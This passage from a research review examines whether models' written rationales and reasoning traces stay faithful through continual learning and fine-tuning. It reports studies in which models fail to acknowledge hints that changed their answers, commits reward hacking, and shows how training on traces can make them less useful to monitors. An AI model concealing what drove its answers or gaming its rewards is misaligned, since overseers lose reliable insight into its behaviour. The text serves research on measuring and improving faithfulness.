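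$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\mathcal{L}_c + (1-\alpha)\big(\beta\mathcal{L}_r + (1-\beta)\mathcal{L}_d\big).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ trains T5 to name the relation directly, $\mathcal{L}_r$ trains it to write the rationale and then the relation, and $\mathcal{L}_d$ trains it to name the relation given the rationale as part of the input. The buffer keeps ten sentences per relation.

The method updates its explanations before each replay, whereas RRR keeps them fixed. It looks for relations that T5 represents in similar ways, and GPT-3.5 replaces the old rationale with one that distinguishes them, for example by explaining why the answer is "followed by" and not "follows". This addresses outdated explanations, such as the long muzzle in the earlier example of dogs and wolves.

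After ten tasks, accuracy on TACRED, which has about 40 relations, was 80.8 per cent, compared with 79.1 for the best earlier method. On FewRel, which has 80 relations, it was 85.1 per cent, compared with 84.7. Without the rewritten rationales, accuracy fell to 80.2 per cent on TACRED and 84.8 on FewRel, so the rationales account for about a third of the lead on TACRED and most of the smaller lead on FewRel.

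The rationales came from another model that had been given the correct answers, so they were not T5's own reasons. Without the answers, that model chose the right relation for only 54.8 per cent of TACRED sentences and 38.7 per cent of FewRel sentences. Some of the rationales are also poor. In the researchers' main illustration, the sentence describes a fourth *Predator* film set between *Predator 2* and *Predators*, but the rationale calls *Predators* the fourth film. After training, T5 correctly predicted that the song "Lonely" is followed by another song, and one reason it generated was that "Lonely" "is mentioned first in the sentence". Xiong and colleagues present this as an example of avoiding shortcuts, but relying on word order could easily be a shortcut.

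### Adding reasoning to each new task

In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained language models on eight tasks in a row, including science questions, code completion and simplifying German text. General reasoning ability declined after most tasks but rose after the science questions, the only task whose answers included reasoning. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 write reasoning for every training example, checked its answers against the correct ones, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the expanded data. In the table, the last column is the sum of the other two, with the published forgetting figures treated as points.

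| Training data | Average score at the end | Forgetting | Average just after each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 examples per task | 23.0 | 19 | 42.0 |
| 500 examples per task, with reasoning | 46.6 | 13 | 59.6 |
| 5,000 examples per task | 48.7 | 8.3 | 57.0 |

With 500 examples per task, training with written reasoning doubled the model's final score. About 18 of the 24 points gained were present just after training on each task, and the other 6 came from reduced forgetting, so the reasoning mainly helped the model learn new tasks. It also helped preserve an older skill. On school mathematics problems outside the task sequence, the model trained with reasoning scored 12.7 points higher than the one trained without it.

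This method does not store old rationales or compare new traces with earlier ones. Its results, like those of Xiong and colleagues' RationaleCL, show that training on written reasons can improve accuracy, but they do not show that a model's own reasons stay stable.

### Consistency across related questions

*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) seeks consistency across related questions rather than across versions of a model. In its example, a model explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can, then answers that penguins cannot fly. To reduce such conflicts, GPT-4 writes follow-up questions that an explanation should settle, and Claude 2 answers them in line with that explanation. Chen and colleagues then fine-tune Llama-2-13B on the results.

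Consistency here is the share of follow-up answers that match what a reader would expect from the first explanation, with a language model as the reader. This share rose from 66.7 to 73.3 per cent on the four datasets used for fine-tuning and from 76.1 to 79.4 per cent on seven others.

A false explanation can spread in this process. In the researchers' example, the consistent follow-up answer is "all birds can fly so penguins can fly". Average accuracy on the seven unseen datasets still rose from 66.5 to 68.8 per cent, but accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 points on three of them. Chen and colleagues also distinguish consistency from faithfulness, so a consistent explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

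One advantage of their measure over comparing texts is that a model can't score well just by repeating an old explanation, because the score depends on its answers to follow-up questions. Researchers could also use the measure to test an update, by taking an explanation the model gave before the update and asking the follow-up questions afterwards.

### Why a text can stay the same when the reasons change

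The probability of writing rationale $r$ and then answer $a$ has two factors:

$$p(r,a\mid x) = p(r\mid x)\;p(a\mid x,r).$$

Training a model to reproduce a stored rationale affects the rationale it writes, but its answer can still depend on the question alone. Suppose a model is given a birdwatcher's note about a small yellow bird among willow leaves. It writes "the yellow plumage and thin bill indicate a yellow warbler" and gives the right answer. If later training teaches it to answer "warbler" whenever a note mentions willows, it can still write the same sentence for the stored note. The rationale and answer would both match the stored ones, even though the answer now depends on the mention of willows.

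T5 can also easily memorise and recite the rationales in RationaleCL's buffer, because it has more than 200 million weights and the buffer holds only about 400 short rationales by the end of the TACRED sequence. This makes the general weakness of explanations that a model is trained to produce greater for text than for saliency maps.

Guo, Hou and colleagues (2025) found in *MLLM-CTBench* that reasoning text often degrades less than answers do when a model is trained on new tasks. They trained two image-and-text models on seven tasks in a row, and a separate model scored the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 100. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, answer scores on old tasks fell by 15.4 points and reasoning scores by 6.5. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the drops were 6.4 and 3.7. The two scales are not strictly comparable, and with the Learning without Forgetting method, LLaVA's reasoning lost more points than its answers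 did. The reasoning scores also don't measure whether the answers depend on the reasoning.

In the same study, Guo and colleagues penalized changes in all the text a model writes, including its reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the penalty kept Qwen's token probabilities close to those of an earlier version. With the penalty, forgetting fell from 10.7 points to 1.9, but the final average score also fell, from 49.2 to 46.8. They did not test whether the preserved text stayed faithful.

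Text may have one advantage over a saliency map, because a trace written before the answer can influence that answer, while a map plays no part in the prediction it explains. If the trace does influence the answer, preserving it preserves part of the computation that produces the answer.

### Testing whether an answer depends on its reasoning

Researchers use several kinds of test:

- **Inserted hints.** Ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. If the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it.
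- **Edited reasoning.** Cut the trace short, insert a mistake or replace some steps with dots. If the answer stays the same, it may not depend on the missing or altered part. Paraphrasing works the other way, because an answer based on the meaning of the reasoning should survive a change of wording.
- **Counterfactual questions.** Change a factor that the reasoning described as decisive, and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes this test and suggests using it as a training objective too.

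*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced the tests that insert mistakes into a model's written reasoning or paraphrase it. The paraphrasing test also checked whether the wording carried hidden information, and the results suggested that any such information was not an important source of accuracy.

Results on the hint test vary widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the rates were 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

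These percentages depend on what researchers count as acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. Leaving out the hint also doesn't prove that the written reasoning is false. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a short text must omit much of a model's computation. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other tests.

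*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning trace with the answer the user sees. In 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model, the model acknowledged the hint only in the trace, and in 11.8 per cent it did so in neither text. A penalty that preserved only the explanation in the answer would therefore often preserve one that omits the hint.

### What further training does to reasoning traces

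Fine-tuning can remove a model's reasoning trace. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate trace. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing complete traces on chemistry questions, while their accuracy rose to 50–57 per cent. Some reasoning may have moved into the visible answer, since the training answers contained explanations.

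On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B still produced a complete trace for 60 per cent of questions and got 98 per cent of those right. Its overall accuracy was 80 per cent, which implies about 53 per cent on the rest. The lack of a complete trace may have lowered accuracy on those questions, or the model may have failed to produce complete traces mainly on harder questions.

One remedy was to mark the trace as empty in the training data and exclude that section from the loss, so that training did not directly reward the model for leaving it blank. With this change, Llama-R1-8B produced complete traces on 62 per cent of chemistry questions, compared with none under its default training format. Training on traces written by GPT-5-mini raised Llama-R1-8B's share to nearly 100 per cent. But with the same approach, Olmo-3-7B produced complete traces on only 24 per cent of chemistry questions and 22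 per cent of mathematics questions. Twist and colleagues measured whether traces were present and complete, but did not measure whether they were faithful.

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested faithfulness by cutting reasoning traces off after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of their steps and checking whether the answer stayed the same. After they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on medical or common-sense questions without reasoning steps, more of its answers stayed the same, which suggests that they depended less on the reasoning.

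Part of the change may reflect worse reasoning. In one published example, the fine-tuned model repeats in step after step that the patient has eye pain and blurry vision, so cutting the trace short would remove almost no information. Fine-tuning had little effect on GPT-4 in this test, but GPT-4's answers tended to stay the same when the trace was cut even before fine-tuning, which left little room for a decline.

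Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness generally fell during such training in models that process images and text. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a related pattern in models that reason through internal states instead of words. Their accuracy could rise during training while their answers responded less to changes in the reasoning path a question required.

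### Training on reasoning traces

Training that rewards or penalises the content of reasoning traces can make them less informative about what a model is doing. Many researchers therefore advise against it where people use the traces to monitor the model.

Leaving traces out of the training objective may not keep them faithful either. Young cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning based only on outcomes made a model use hints more often, but its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds that language models generally show no systematic preference for faithful reasoning, and proposes a training method that favours it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats unfaithful traces as a problem to fix, and asks researchers who use traces as evidence to test them first.

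These proposals focus on the link between the reasoning and the answer, which recitation does not change. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, train models so that information from the question reaches the answer through the reasoning trace rather than by a direct shortcut. They report that this made the trace more likely to reveal shortcuts and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. In some settings, it also made models less likely to follow wrong hints.

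The study of image-and-text models also tested a simpler reward, which gave credit only when the answer was right and the reasoning supported it. This helped keep answers and reasoning consistent, but the study also reports training that collapsed onto shortcuts instead of teaching the model to tell valid reasoning from invalid.

*LIFT* (2025) combines training for faithfulness with a penalty on change. One term trains the model to continue from an altered reasoning step with the reasoning and answer that follow from it. The other keeps the model's outputs close to those of a frozen copy from before fine-tuning. In continual learning, the frozen copy could be the model from before the latest task. The first term would encourage the answer to depend on the written reasoning, and the second would limit how much both change. LIFT was designed for a single round of fine-tuning, so its effect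 over a sequence of tasks is unknown.
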